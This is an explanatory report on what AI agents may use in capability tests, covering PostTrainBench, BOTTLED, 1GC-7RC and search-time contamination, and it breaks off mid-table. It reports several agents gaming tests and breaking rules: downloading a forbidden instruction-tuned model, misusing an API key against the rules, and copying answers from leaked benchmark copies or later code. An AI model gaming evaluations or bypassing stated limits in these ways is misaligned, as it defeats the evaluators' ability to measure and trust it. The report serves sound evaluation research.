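# What AI agents may use during capability tests: models, datasets, tools, internet access and frozen model caches

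## What evaluators let an agent use, and what the score is meant to measure

In a capability test, an evaluator gives an AI agent a task, a computer and a set of resources, then scores the result. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run these tests to find out what a model can do and to compare it with other models. The resources differ considerably between tests. Some evaluators cut the agent off from every network, while others give it open internet access, a stock of trained models and a budget for calling other AI systems. Two teams can therefore run the same tasks on the same model and report different scores, even if neither made a mistake. This problem is greatest in tests of machine-learning work, where the agent has to choose models and data to build on. The evaluator's decision about what to offer partly determines how hard the task is.

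### Agents, sandboxes and checkpoints

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps without a person. The model reads the task and writes a command, a program called the scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, until it submits an answer or runs out of time. The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, also gives the model its tools and manages its context, which is the text the model receives at each step. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model and the scaffolding software that equips it with tools.

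As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, anyone who tests an agent is testing a model and a scaffold together. The scaffold can have a large effect on the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, and compared a purpose-built scaffold with a general one on two of the benchmarks. The purpose-built scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark where agents reproduce published computational research, and in 11 of 12 on one where they repair faults in open-source software. The models date from 2025, so the size of the effect on current models is uncertain.

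The agent's commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment (usually a container or a virtual machine) that keeps them away from the evaluator's other systems. A sandbox can still have internet access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test of hacking skill in July 2026, described in its *Incident Report*. It used virtual machines to separate the agents from the rest of its infrastructure, but deliberately gave them open internet access.

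Machine-learning tasks also involve checkpoints, which are saved sets of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who has a checkpoint file can run the model or train it further. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a question with an answer or with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions, often on example requests paired with good replies. If the task is to teach a base model to follow instructions, an agent that can download the instruction-tuned version of the same model already has what the task asks it to produce.

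The usual place to find checkpoints is Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets that users upload. The site also hosts benchmark questions and answers, and Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark there instead of solving the task. Package registries host software libraries. An agent working in Python normally fetches a library from the registry PyPI with a single command, and it can usually choose among many old and new versions.

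### Access conditions

Access conditions are everything an evaluator lets the agent use. They have seven parts.

| Part | What the evaluator decides |
|---|---|
| Models | Which checkpoints the agent can load, and whether instruction-tuned ones are among them |
| Datasets | Which data the agent can train on or consult |
| Tools | Which software the agent has, such as a command line, a browser or a code editor |
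| Network | No connection, a few permitted addresses, or the open internet |
| Computing power | How many processors the agent gets, and of what kind |
| Time | How many hours or steps the agent has |
| Paid AI calls | Which commercial AI systems the agent can query, and how much it can spend on them |

The resources an agent may use overlap. An open internet connection gives it access to models, datasets and software whether or not the evaluator listed them, and a large budget for AI calls lets a weak agent hand the hard part of a task to a stronger model. Specifying a resource does not always keep it the same between runs. Kapoor and colleagues report that some providers change the weights behind a model address without notice, so two runs with the same stated budget for AI calls may have used different weights.

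Letting an agent use outside resources is like allowing books in a law exam. In a closed-book exam, candidates have to remember the law and reason from it. With books, a candidate who remembers little can still do well on the same question by quickly finding the right statute and applying it properly. Both are reasonable exams, but their marks aren't comparable because they measure different abilities. If the permitted books include a copy of the model answers, the exam tests whether the candidate notices it.

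### What the rules permit, what the agent can reach, what it uses

The exam comparison leaves out that what an agent is permitted to use can differ from what it can reach. The task prompt or the benchmark's documentation defines what is permitted. The sandbox and the network determine what the agent can reach, regardless of the prompt. Only the transcript, the record of what the agent did during the run, shows what it used.

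The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. CAISI gave the agents internet access so that they could install the packages a task required. But maintainers had long since fixed those bugs in later versions, so the agents could also use the connection to get the repaired code. When Hamin and Edelman reviewed CAISI's old transcripts in 2025, they found runs in which agents had read the newer code on GitHub or installed it with a package manager. Only the transcripts could show which agents had done this.

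Poorly worded rules can also affect what a score measures. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists faults in CAISI's own prompts. The prompt for a set of hacking puzzles did not forbid agents from looking up published walkthroughs. On a benchmark where agents exploit a known software vulnerability, the prompt forbade looking up more information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. An agent that followed this second prompt exactly had less to work with than the evaluators intended. If some models ignore or stretch unclear rules more often than others, as CAISI notes, a comparison between them partly reflects that tendency.

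Conversely, the rules may permit something that the sandbox fails to supply. In three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents met at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a software library that failed to load, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. This doesn't establish that the obstacles caused the failures, but it does mean that a list of permitted resources is weak evidence of what an agent could actually use.

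Evaluators often do not publish a list of what an agent may use. CAISI was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other groups ran it without. It learned of the difference from transcripts those groups had posted, because the benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting.

### What the score stands for

Whether any of these mismatches makes a score misleading depends on what the score is meant to measure. The ability a test is meant to measure is called its construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. A test has construct validity when it measures its intended construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of construct validity to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things they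 could not verify directly, such as personality.

One such check is whether scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a history trivia test. If they don't, there is little reason to think the two benchmarks measure mathematical ability in particular. Access conditions can make this check misleading. If evaluators allowed web search only on the mathematics benchmarks, the two scores might correlate because both depend on how well the agent searches.

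The same result can be read very differently depending on what the test is meant to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best solution, with 60 comparisons, is public. The agent submitted that published network, and the grader gave it full marks, although the agent's transcript contained no search for a solution of its own.

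If the test is meant to measure skill at solving problems alone, the full mark is almost meaningless, because the agent solved nothing. The mark looks fair if the test is meant to measure skill at finding and using existing solutions, since an engineer who needs a sorting network should use the best published one.

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities want to measure the harm an agent could do outside the test. They have reason to allow broad access, because a real attacker would be well equipped. AISI gave agents an open internet connection because it wanted conditions that reflect what a capable human attacker could do. CAISI accepts that, for certain tasks, full internet access may be the most realistic way to find the ceiling of a model's abilities. But access to a published solution to the test still inflates the estimate, because an attacker would not have one for a real target.

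### The protocol as part of the measurement

Shao and colleagues turn this into a general argument. A benchmark, on their account, is more than a dataset and a metric. It is a whole protocol, which they write as

$$\mathcal{P} = \{E, I, S, V\},$$

where *E* is the environment the agent works in, *I* the flow of information to it, *S* the rule that assigns the score, and *V* the checks that the agent earned the score in the intended way. A score has protocol validity when the protocol keeps the intended ability necessary for success. The consequence they draw is a strong one: every action open to the agent that can raise its score belongs to the task in effect, whatever the task description contains. An evaluator who adds a web connection to an unchanged set of questions has made a new test.

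They break a failure of validity into steps. The protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the resulting score misleads. Each link needs separate evidence. A readable answer file does no damage if the agent never opens it, or opens it and gains no credit from it. Breaking a rule is not required at all, since an ordinary and fully permitted web search can invalidate a measurement. Nor, strictly, is any action by the agent, because a faulty grader can award marks to an empty submission. Where a fair comparison exists, they measure the damage as

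$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score obtained through the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

To see how often this happens, they built HackDetect. A program picks out suspect passages from a finished run, a language model judges whether they show exposure, use and credit, and further checks compare that judgment with the run's records. They applied it to 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks, they found misleading scores in 331 of 494 transcripts (67.0%), mostly because agents had found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. All 494 were passing runs, out of 960 attempts, so the confirmed cases make up about a third of all attempts. On AutoLab, the benchmark with the sorting network, they found misleading scores in 24 of 36 transcripts. Everywhere else the rate was 21.7% or lower,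 and five sets of transcripts had no cases, including the 139 transcripts from MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Five other sets contained only runs that the researchers had already picked out as suspicious, so their rates don't measure how common the problem is on those benchmarks.

On 53 Frontier Science transcripts that people had labelled by hand, the judge caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest derivations. Because it missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, the Frontier Science count is more likely to be too low than too high. False positives matter more on benchmarks where copying is rare, because at a similar error rate they would make up a larger share of the flagged transcripts.

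There is less evidence on how much shortcuts raise scores. Shao and colleagues report gaps of 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, but these come from only five cases. One is a shortcut they built themselves, and two rely on scores published by the makers of another benchmark. The Frontier Science gap of 0.447 is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average of the remaining runs (0.403), and these two groups may also have differed in other ways. The five cases are good evidence that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but they don't show how much one typically adds.

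An audit of this kind also cannot decide what a benchmark should measure. HackDetect takes the intended ability from the benchmark's specification and checks whether the agent bypassed it. On Frontier Science, the problem the judge describes is nearly always that the agent retrieved and copied the source instead of deriving the answer independently. A company that wants an assistant to find the right paper and apply it could count many of the same runs as successes. Someone has to choose which ability to measure before setting access conditions that fit it.

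### Contamination and elicitation

Training-data contamination means that the evaluated model's training data included test material. The model may then recall an answer that the evaluator wanted it to work out.

Search-time contamination happens when an agent retrieves test material or answers during a test. Evaluators can reduce it by changing what the agent can access, but this doesn't help with material the model has already learned.

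Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test through tools, prompts, time and resources. If an evaluator does this poorly, for instance by withholding a tool the model uses well, the score will be lower than the model could achieve.

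## Models, datasets, tools and internet access in current benchmarks

Benchmarks of machine-learning work differ most on whether an agent may build on other people's models and data. Engineers routinely start from an existing model, so a realistic test has to allow downloads, but the agent can then download the model it was asked to produce. Three 2026 benchmarks, PostTrainBench, BOTTLED and 1GC-7RC, handle this problem in very different ways.

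### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training on their own. Post-training is the stage of development that turns a base model into a useful assistant. The aim is to learn how far agents can automate AI research, and the researchers chose post-training because standard benchmarks measure its results directly.

In each run, the agent gets one base model and one target benchmark, and has to raise the model's score on that benchmark. The four base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, all small models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They come from three model families so that the results don't depend on the quirks of one. Pairing each model with each of the seven target benchmarks gives 28 combinations.

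The table gives average scores over the four base models, as of March 2026. The last column shows scores for the instruction-tuned versions that the models' developers released.

| Target benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the total | Base models, untrained | After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
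| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.22 | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Medical conversations | 0.18 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions | 0.11 | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 0.09 | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 0.07 | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | | | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

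#### What the agent gets

The agent works for up to ten hours on one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used to train AI models. At the rental prices Rank and colleagues assume, this costs up to $30 per pairing and $840 for all 28. They chose the ten-hour limit to make large-scale testing practical, and they accept that real post-training takes far longer. The official instruction-tuned models had thousands of hours of processor time, so their 51.1% is a reference point and was not achieved under the agent's limits.

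In PostTrainBench, the agent has unrestricted internet access. Its machine already has the usual Python libraries for training language models, and it may install others as long as its final model runs without them. It also gets a script that scores a model on the target benchmark. The researchers supply no starter code, training data or recommended settings, because they want the agent to choose its own approach. Evaluators using the benchmark's public code repository, aisa-group's *PostTrainBench*, download some Hugging Face files before the first run, which saves time. The agent can still download other files itself.

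In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It searched the web for a suitable public dataset and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first training attempt, on 203,178 examples, was 38% complete when the command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a round of training. The trained model failed to load because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded the file from Hugging Face. After one more round of training, it submitted a model that scored 37.3% on the 150 questions it had checked, up from zero on a first sample of 20.

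Without an internet connection, this agent would have had to write its own training data and find another source for the missing file. Most agents also spent their effort on data. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, and they always did so after fine-tuning. Most agents then revised their data and settings instead of trying a different method. A high score on PostTrainBench therefore depends heavily on finding or making good examples, which is much easier with open internet access.

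#### What the rules forbid

The agent may not train on questions or answers from the target benchmark, or edit the scoring script or the templates that format the questions. It may train only the base model it received, and it must submit a version it trained itself. The prompt also forbids downloading the instruction-tuned version of that model. Without this rule, an agent could submit that version and roughly double the best score in the table. In an early trial, Claude downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base model, so the researchers rewrote the prompt.

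Another AI agent reviews the code from each run for violations, and a run that fails the review gets the untrained base model's score. The reviewer's rules differ somewhat from those in the agent's prompt. They permit downloading other models to look at them or run them, and give an instruction-tuned version of the base model as an example of a model that the agent may not train, submit or examine internally. An agent that follows its prompt exactly will never download that version, but one that doesn't could download it, use it to generate thousands of answers and train the base model on them. The reviewer's rules on models would not clearly forbid this.

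The reviewer's instructions on data are stricter than the agent's. The agent's prompt forbids only the test data itself, but the reviewer is told to count it as a violation if it is impossible to tell whether the training data overlaps with the test. This difference matters because many public datasets contain examples taken from other datasets, and an agent may not know where its examples came from.

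Rank and colleagues expect that agents will probably need distillation (training a small model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model), reinforcement learning or new methods to match the official models. Under their rules, an agent can download any other open model and use it as a teacher. The supply of good open models grows every month, so a later agent has better teachers to choose from even if it is no more skilled.

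Commercial AI systems are another possible teacher, and the rules for using them are tighter. The scoring script for the writing and medical benchmarks uses GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to grade answers, so the agent needs a working key to OpenAI's paid service. The researchers forbid it to use the key for anything else because they don't want it to buy training data. This is only a written rule, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke it in at least one run. The rule also doesn't stop an agent from writing training examples itself, as Claude Opus 4.5 did for the medical benchmark by inventing patients' questions and suitable replies. The agent's own model is then the teacher, and a more knowledgeable model will write better examples whether or not it is better at research.

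#### How far the score reflects training skill

Rank and colleagues keep the question format fixed so that the score rises through training, not better prompts. This puts untrained base models at a disadvantage. They average 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where random guessing would give 25%, because they often fail to answer in the required form. When the researchers dropped the chat format and put a few worked examples in the prompt, the same models averaged 18.1% across the seven benchmarks without any training. The best agent's 23.2% is only about five points higher. The researchers expect that teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers could raise its score to around 30%.

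The way they combine the seven benchmarks also matters. Each one gets a weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where the two terms are the average scores of the official instruction-tuned models and of the base models on benchmark *i*. The researchers then scale the weights to add up to 1. Official training adds 27.5 points on AIME and 83.5 on BFCL, so a point gained on AIME counts about three times as much. Even so, BFCL accounts for over a third of Claude Opus 4.6's gain in the weighted average, because the agent improved so much on it and so little on most of the others. BFCL is also where agents most clearly beat the official models. One brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version, though Google was training a general assistant and the agent was training for a single test.

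An agent with access to the scoring script can train several versions of a model, score each on the target benchmark and submit the best one. No rule forbids this, and it resembles normal engineering practice. But the best version may have scored highest partly by luck on those particular questions, so its score can overstate how well it would do on new questions of the same kind.

#### The leaderboard

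The March results put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 23.2%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 21.6% and GPT-5.2 with 21.4%. The top agents each had three runs per pairing, and their scores differ by about as much as scores vary between runs, so the order is uncertain. According to the benchmark's website, PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.7 took first place when the team added it on 24 April 2026. Models have advanced a good deal since then, so the spring results are a poor guide to what the best agents can now do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

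Not all leaderboard entries ran under the same conditions. Many agents stop long before their ten hours are up, and for entries marked "Reprompted", a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early. *PostTrainBench*, a summary by the research institute Epoch AI that republishes the leaderboard's scores, describes the benchmark as permitting no human interaction, which is accurate only for the standard entries.

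Rank and colleagues plan harder versions of their benchmark, with new target benchmarks and newer base models. Scores from different versions won't be directly comparable, because a newer base model may have a different starting score and respond differently to training.

### BOTTLED

PostTrainBench limits an agent's time but has no stated limit on how much text its model may process. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) built the BOTTLED benchmark around such a limit in *Agent in a Bottle*. BOTTLED gives an agent millions of instances of one narrow task, and the limit is far too low for the agent's own model to process each one. The agent has to build something that needs less computation, such as a small trained model or an ordinary program, and run that on the whole batch. The researchers call this bottling.

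The benchmark has three tasks:

- MAVE has about 4.77 million items, each asking for one attribute of a product, such as its material, from the text of an Amazon listing.
- ESCI has about 2.62 million pairs of a search query and a product, and asks how well the product matches the query.
- RAID has about 5.62 million documents, and asks how likely it is that a language model wrote each one.

The agent gets all the items at the start, but no correct answers or scoring script. Unlike an agent in PostTrainBench, it therefore can't choose between solutions by trying them on the test. If it needs labelled examples, it has to make them or find them elsewhere.

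#### The token budget

Each run lasts up to ten hours, a limit taken from PostTrainBench, on one A100 processor with 40 GB of memory. The agent also has eight ordinary processor cores and 64 GB of main memory, and may install any software it wants. Its budget for AI calls is five million weighted tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers charge for AI models by the token. The cost of a call is

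$$c = t_{\text{in}} + \tfrac{1}{10}\,t_{\text{cache}} + 2\,t_{\text{out}},$$

where the terms count new input tokens, input tokens that the provider has kept from an earlier call, and output tokens. A call with 1,000 new input tokens and 100 output tokens costs 1,200. The tokens that the agent uses to plan and write code come out of the same budget, so an agent that deliberates at length has less left for labelling examples.

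The budget is tight. In a simple baseline, Sonthalia and colleagues had GLM 5.3 Flash label randomly chosen items until it had used five million tokens. This produced 12,765 labels for MAVE, 9,412 for ESCI and 6,567 for RAID, less than 0.4% of the items in each task. They then trained two small language models on these labels with standard settings and ran them on the full batch.

The better of these two small models beat 31 of the 60 agent runs. The budget therefore allowed a better result than about half the runs achieved, and many low scores must come from the agents' own decisions. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because most of the agents could not call GLM 5.3 Flash to make their labels.

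Giving every agent the same number of tokens does not give them the same amount of money. The formula counts an output token as two input tokens, but for the ten models in the study, providers charged three to six times as much for output as for input. Prices also vary widely between models. A run cost $0.81 on average with GLM 5.3 Flash and $29.02 with Claude Opus 5. The researchers score each task as

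$$r = \frac{s - b}{a - b},$$

where *s* is the agent's score, *b* the score of uninformative answers and *a* that of perfect answers. Opus 5 averaged 0.42 on this measure and GLM 5.3 Flash averaged 0.39. With a budget in dollars instead of tokens, GLM 5.3 Flash could have made many more calls, and the order might have been different.

#### Which models the agent can use

An agent in BOTTLED may call only the model it runs on, so an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 can't call Claude Opus 5. Sonthalia and colleagues set this limit because they don't want future models to score higher simply because more AI systems are available to call.

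But this protection covers only paid calls. The agent can still download open models from the internet, and their number is also growing. An agent tested a year from now could label its examples with a better open model than any available today, without paying for tokens. Scores from different years would then partly reflect what was available to download, the effect the researchers wanted to avoid.

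Agents do use downloaded models. In both of its MAVE runs, Sonnet 5 downloaded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, and ran it on all the items without further training. The downloaded model scored only 0.194 and 0.113, whereas Sonnet 5 scored 0.444 when it answered a sample of the items directly. Submitting somebody else's instruction-tuned model unchanged would count as cheating in PostTrainBench, but in BOTTLED it is just a weak solution, because the researchers care about the quality and cost of the answers, not who trained the model.

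#### The network

All the agent's internet traffic passes through a proxy, a server that records each request and can refuse it. The proxy blocks addresses that host the three datasets or models trained directly on those datasets' labels, and allows everything else. When it refuses a request, it returns a message that the resource is prohibited and that the agent should not try to get around the block.

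The researchers block these addresses to test whether an agent can build a solution rather than find a finished one. No list will include every copy of a dataset, so another AI agent reviews each run afterwards. The reviewer found that in one of 60 runs, the agent had used a model trained partly on RAID.

BOTTLED and PostTrainBench also differ in their scaffolds. BOTTLED runs every model in the same scaffold, an open-source program called OpenCode, so that differences in score come from the models. PostTrainBench mostly runs Claude models in Anthropic's scaffold and GPT models in OpenAI's. Using each developer's own scaffold probably shows each model closer to its best, but makes it harder to tell how much of a higher score is due to the model.

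### 1GC-7RC

Agents in PostTrainBench and BOTTLED can search the internet for help. *1GC-7RC* ("One Graphic Card, Seven Research Challenges"; Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) forbids this almost completely, in order to measure what an agent knows about machine learning rather than how well it uses models that others have trained. In each task, the agent must train a model from scratch on a supplied dataset, using one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

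The seven tasks cover text generation, text classification, image classification, image segmentation, molecular graphs, tables and time series. The researchers wanted this breadth so that an agent couldn't do well by knowing only one field. Each task has a time limit of between 40 minutes and two hours. The limits are deliberately short so that the agent has to decide when to stop trying new ideas and train its best one for longer.

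The agent may not use the internet, install software or leave its working directory. On six of the seven tasks, it may not use pretrained weights either. It starts with more code than an agent in PostTrainBench. The researchers supply a script that prepares the data and scores the result, which the agent may not change, and a simple training script that it has to improve. The final scoring uses the original script outside the agent's workspace. After each run, the researchers check the logs and files, and they disqualify any run that broke the rules.

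#### The exception for segmentation

In the image segmentation task, the agent has 80 minutes and only 1,464 training images to build a model that labels every pixel of a picture with the object it belongs to. Kampa and colleagues judged that nobody could train a competitive model from scratch under these limits, so they allow pretrained weights on this task alone. They download two DINOv3 image models in advance and place them in the agent's workspace, and the agent may build on either, both or neither.

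The advantage of this small stock of models over open downloads is that every agent chooses from the same two files, so an agent tested next year gets no benefit from better image models released in the meantime. But with only two candidates, and a starter script that already uses one of them, the task hardly tests whether the agent can find a suitable model among thousands.

#### What a ban on outside help leaves in

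An agent without internet access can still use outside knowledge, because its model has learned from a great deal of public text and code. Kampa and colleagues accept this and describe the benchmark as a test of the knowledge a model picked up in training. But they also chose well-established datasets, so that their results would be easy to compare with earlier work. People have published many solutions for such datasets, and an agent may remember a good design for one of them.

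The choice of scoring data has a smaller effect. The researchers score the model on a held-out test set for the graph, table and time-series tasks, and on the validation set for the other four. Developers normally use the validation set to choose between versions of a model, so an agent that tries many versions can get a score that is slightly too high, as in PostTrainBench.

### Earlier benchmarks

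Older benchmarks generally allowed pretrained models and gave agents more time. In *MLE-bench*, agents attempt 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. According to the comparison by Kampa and colleagues, agents have 24 hours and may use pretrained models, and the benchmark compares their results with the scores that earned human competitors a medal. These thresholds stay the same while pretrained models improve, so an agent that can load a model released after a competition closed has an advantage over the human competitors.

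*RE-Bench* has seven open-ended AI research tasks with an eight-hour limit. It allows pretrained weights and includes results from human experts for comparison. In the older *MLAgentBench*, agents try to improve on given solutions to 13 machine-learning tasks, with no strict time limit. In *PaperBench*, agents try to replicate published AI research.

Kampa and colleagues object to several of these designs because an agent can do well by using a strong pretrained model, without knowing much about how to design one. Rank and colleagues find the earlier benchmarks too narrow and want agents to have more freedom in their methods and data. The two groups want to measure different abilities. PostTrainBench is more useful to a company that wants to know whether an agent could take over part of its model development, since the company's engineers would have the internet too. 1GC-7RC is the better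 test of whether an agent understands how to design and train a model.

### The three designs compared

The table sets out the access conditions of the three 2026 benchmarks.

| | PostTrainBench | BOTTLED | 1GC-7RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Any download except the instruction-tuned version of the assigned model; the agent may train and submit only the assigned one | Any download except models trained on the test labels | None, except two supplied image models for segmentation |
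| Data | Any except the target benchmark's test data | All the test items without answers, plus any public data except the three test datasets | The supplied dataset only |
| Network | Unrestricted | Open, through a proxy that blocks listed addresses | Forbidden |
| Computing power and time | One H100 for 10 hours | One A100 (40 GB) for 10 hours | One A100 (80 GB) for 40 to 120 minutes |
| AI calls | OpenAI's service, for the scoring script only | The agent's own model, up to five million weighted tokens including the agent's own work | None, because the internet is forbidden |
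| Supplied code | A scoring script | None | A data and scoring script, and a simple training script |

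## Answers found on the internet during the test

PostTrainBench and BOTTLED let agents use most of the internet, so an agent may come across test questions and answers posted there. Most of the evidence on how often this happens, and how much it raises scores, comes from other kinds of tests: exam-style questions, software repair and hacking puzzles.

### What counts as search-time contamination

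*Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), by Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, defines search-time contamination as an agent retrieving material that reveals something about the answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself".

Online material counts as contamination if it was derived from the evaluation set, as with a copy of the test on Hugging Face or a blog post that works through one of its questions. Consulting a chemistry textbook is legitimate research, even though it may contain clues to a chemistry question, because the textbook wasn't based on the test.

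Search-time contamination usually follows a request that the transcript records, whereas training-data contamination may leave no sign in the transcript. As CAISI points out, search-time contamination can also affect a model that is older than the test, because the answer only has to be online when the test is run.

The Scale AI definition fits sets of questions better than sets of old software bugs. A bug-fixing benchmark takes its tasks from a project's history, so the repaired code existed before the benchmark and does not derive from the evaluation set. CAISI's category of solution contamination covers this case because it includes any solution that depends on information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the real situation the test imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug has no later version of the code from which to copy the repair.

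NIST's *Background*, the introduction to CAISI's review of its own tests, defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the agent understood or intended.

A library's documentation is almost always legitimate reference material. In hacking tests, CAISI saw agents consult documentation and command cheat sheets, and look up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers. It counted all of this as legitimate. It is less clear whether documentation written after a bug was fixed is legitimate, because it may describe exactly the behaviour the hidden tests check.

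Whether an agent may use a forum thread about the bug it is asked to fix depends on the thread's date and contents. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) sets the cutoff at the base state, which is the version of the code that the agent receives together with the history that led to it. The agent may not use information from after that point or anything that encodes the answer. It could use a thread in which users describe the symptoms, but not a later reply that links to the finished repair.

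Sometimes such a thread is part of the task itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a bug report may already contain the intended algorithm or a link to the repair, and that the agent has legitimate access to this text. It cites a 2024 review that found solution leakage in 32.67% of one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench. If the benchmark is meant to measure how well agents work out repairs from ordinary bug reports, a leaked solution changes the task, and cutting off internet access doesn't remove the solution from the report.

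A later version of the code is contamination if the agent reads it to find the repair. But Gui counts an ordinary look through a project's full history as honest, even if it reveals later changes, because the agent was not looking for them. That is a sensible way to judge the agent's conduct, but NIST's criterion works better for judging the score, because the agent has seen the repair even if it found it by accident.

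An agent finding a question and its answer on the benchmark's own dataset page is the clearest case. A visit to the page is weaker evidence that the agent saw the answer, because some pages show only the questions and some search tools can't read the data on them.

### Benchmark copies on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity in May and June 2025: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They used three benchmarks designed for models without internet access. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-written questions from over a hundred fields, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The researchers recorded every source an agent retrieved and marked a question as contaminated if any source was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face.

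| Benchmark | Questions | Questions marked as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 2,500 | 3.4% for each agent |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA | 448, each asked four times | 1.9% to 4.2% |

The headline figure of about 3% therefore describes HLE better than the whole study. Over all the runs, the share is 2.1%.

Access to the original HLE and GPQA datasets on Hugging Face was restricted, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some had removed the marker strings that let AI developers recognise test data and keep it out of training. In one run, Sonar Deep Research calculated an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of HLE and submitted that instead.

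On HLE, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher. Neither showed such a gain on GPQA. This comparison is weak evidence of whether finding copies helped, because the questions for which an agent finds a copy may be easier or harder than the rest. So Han and colleagues asked the contaminated questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Sonar Deep Research's accuracy also fell on GPQA, where the first comparison had shown no gain.

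This second result is much stronger, because the questions are the same in both conditions. Its effect on a benchmark's total is small, though. If *p* is the share of contaminated questions and *d* is the fall in accuracy on them, the total changes by

$$\Delta = p \times d = 0.03 \times 15 = 0.45 \text{ points}.$$

NIST's *Background* repeats the 15% as a drop in the models' performance, without mentioning that it applies only to the contaminated questions. A reader could easily think the overall effect was over thirty times larger than it was.

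Han and colleagues argue that 3% of questions can be decisive on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini by only 2.2 points. But 0.45 points is about a fifth of that gap, and it would affect a ranking only if one agent found the copies more often than the other. Agents do differ in how often they find them. The search agents that the researchers tried from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

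The 3% figure is imprecise because of how the program detected copies. It searched for Hugging Face addresses containing a string such as "gpqa" or "hle", so it missed copies on other sites or under other names. It could also flag an unrelated dataset, because "hle" occurs in words such as "athlete".

### Three grades of leakage in medical questions

An address alone doesn't reveal whether a page contained the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore graded what agents found:

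- Benchmark metadata leakage: a search returns addresses that point to a benchmark or to a site that hosts exam questions.
- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page with the wording or source of the question, but not its answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the agent opens a page with both the question and its correct answer.

For the most serious grade, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared each retrieved page with the question. Its instructions reserved the grade for pages that contained long passages of the question word for word, with the correct answer beside them. A similar practice question with different numbers counted as legitimate research, as did a clinical guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer. On 160 questions that people had also labelled, DeepSeek V4 Pro found 83.3% of the leaks with no false alarms.

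The study used six medical or biological benchmarks, with 6,803 questions in total. The researchers chose this field partly because exam-preparation sites widely reproduce its questions. The main agent was Tongyi Deep Research, an open model from Alibaba, where some of the researchers work.

| Benchmark | Questions | Questions with an explicit answer leak | Score without web search | Score with web search |
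|---|---|---|---|---|
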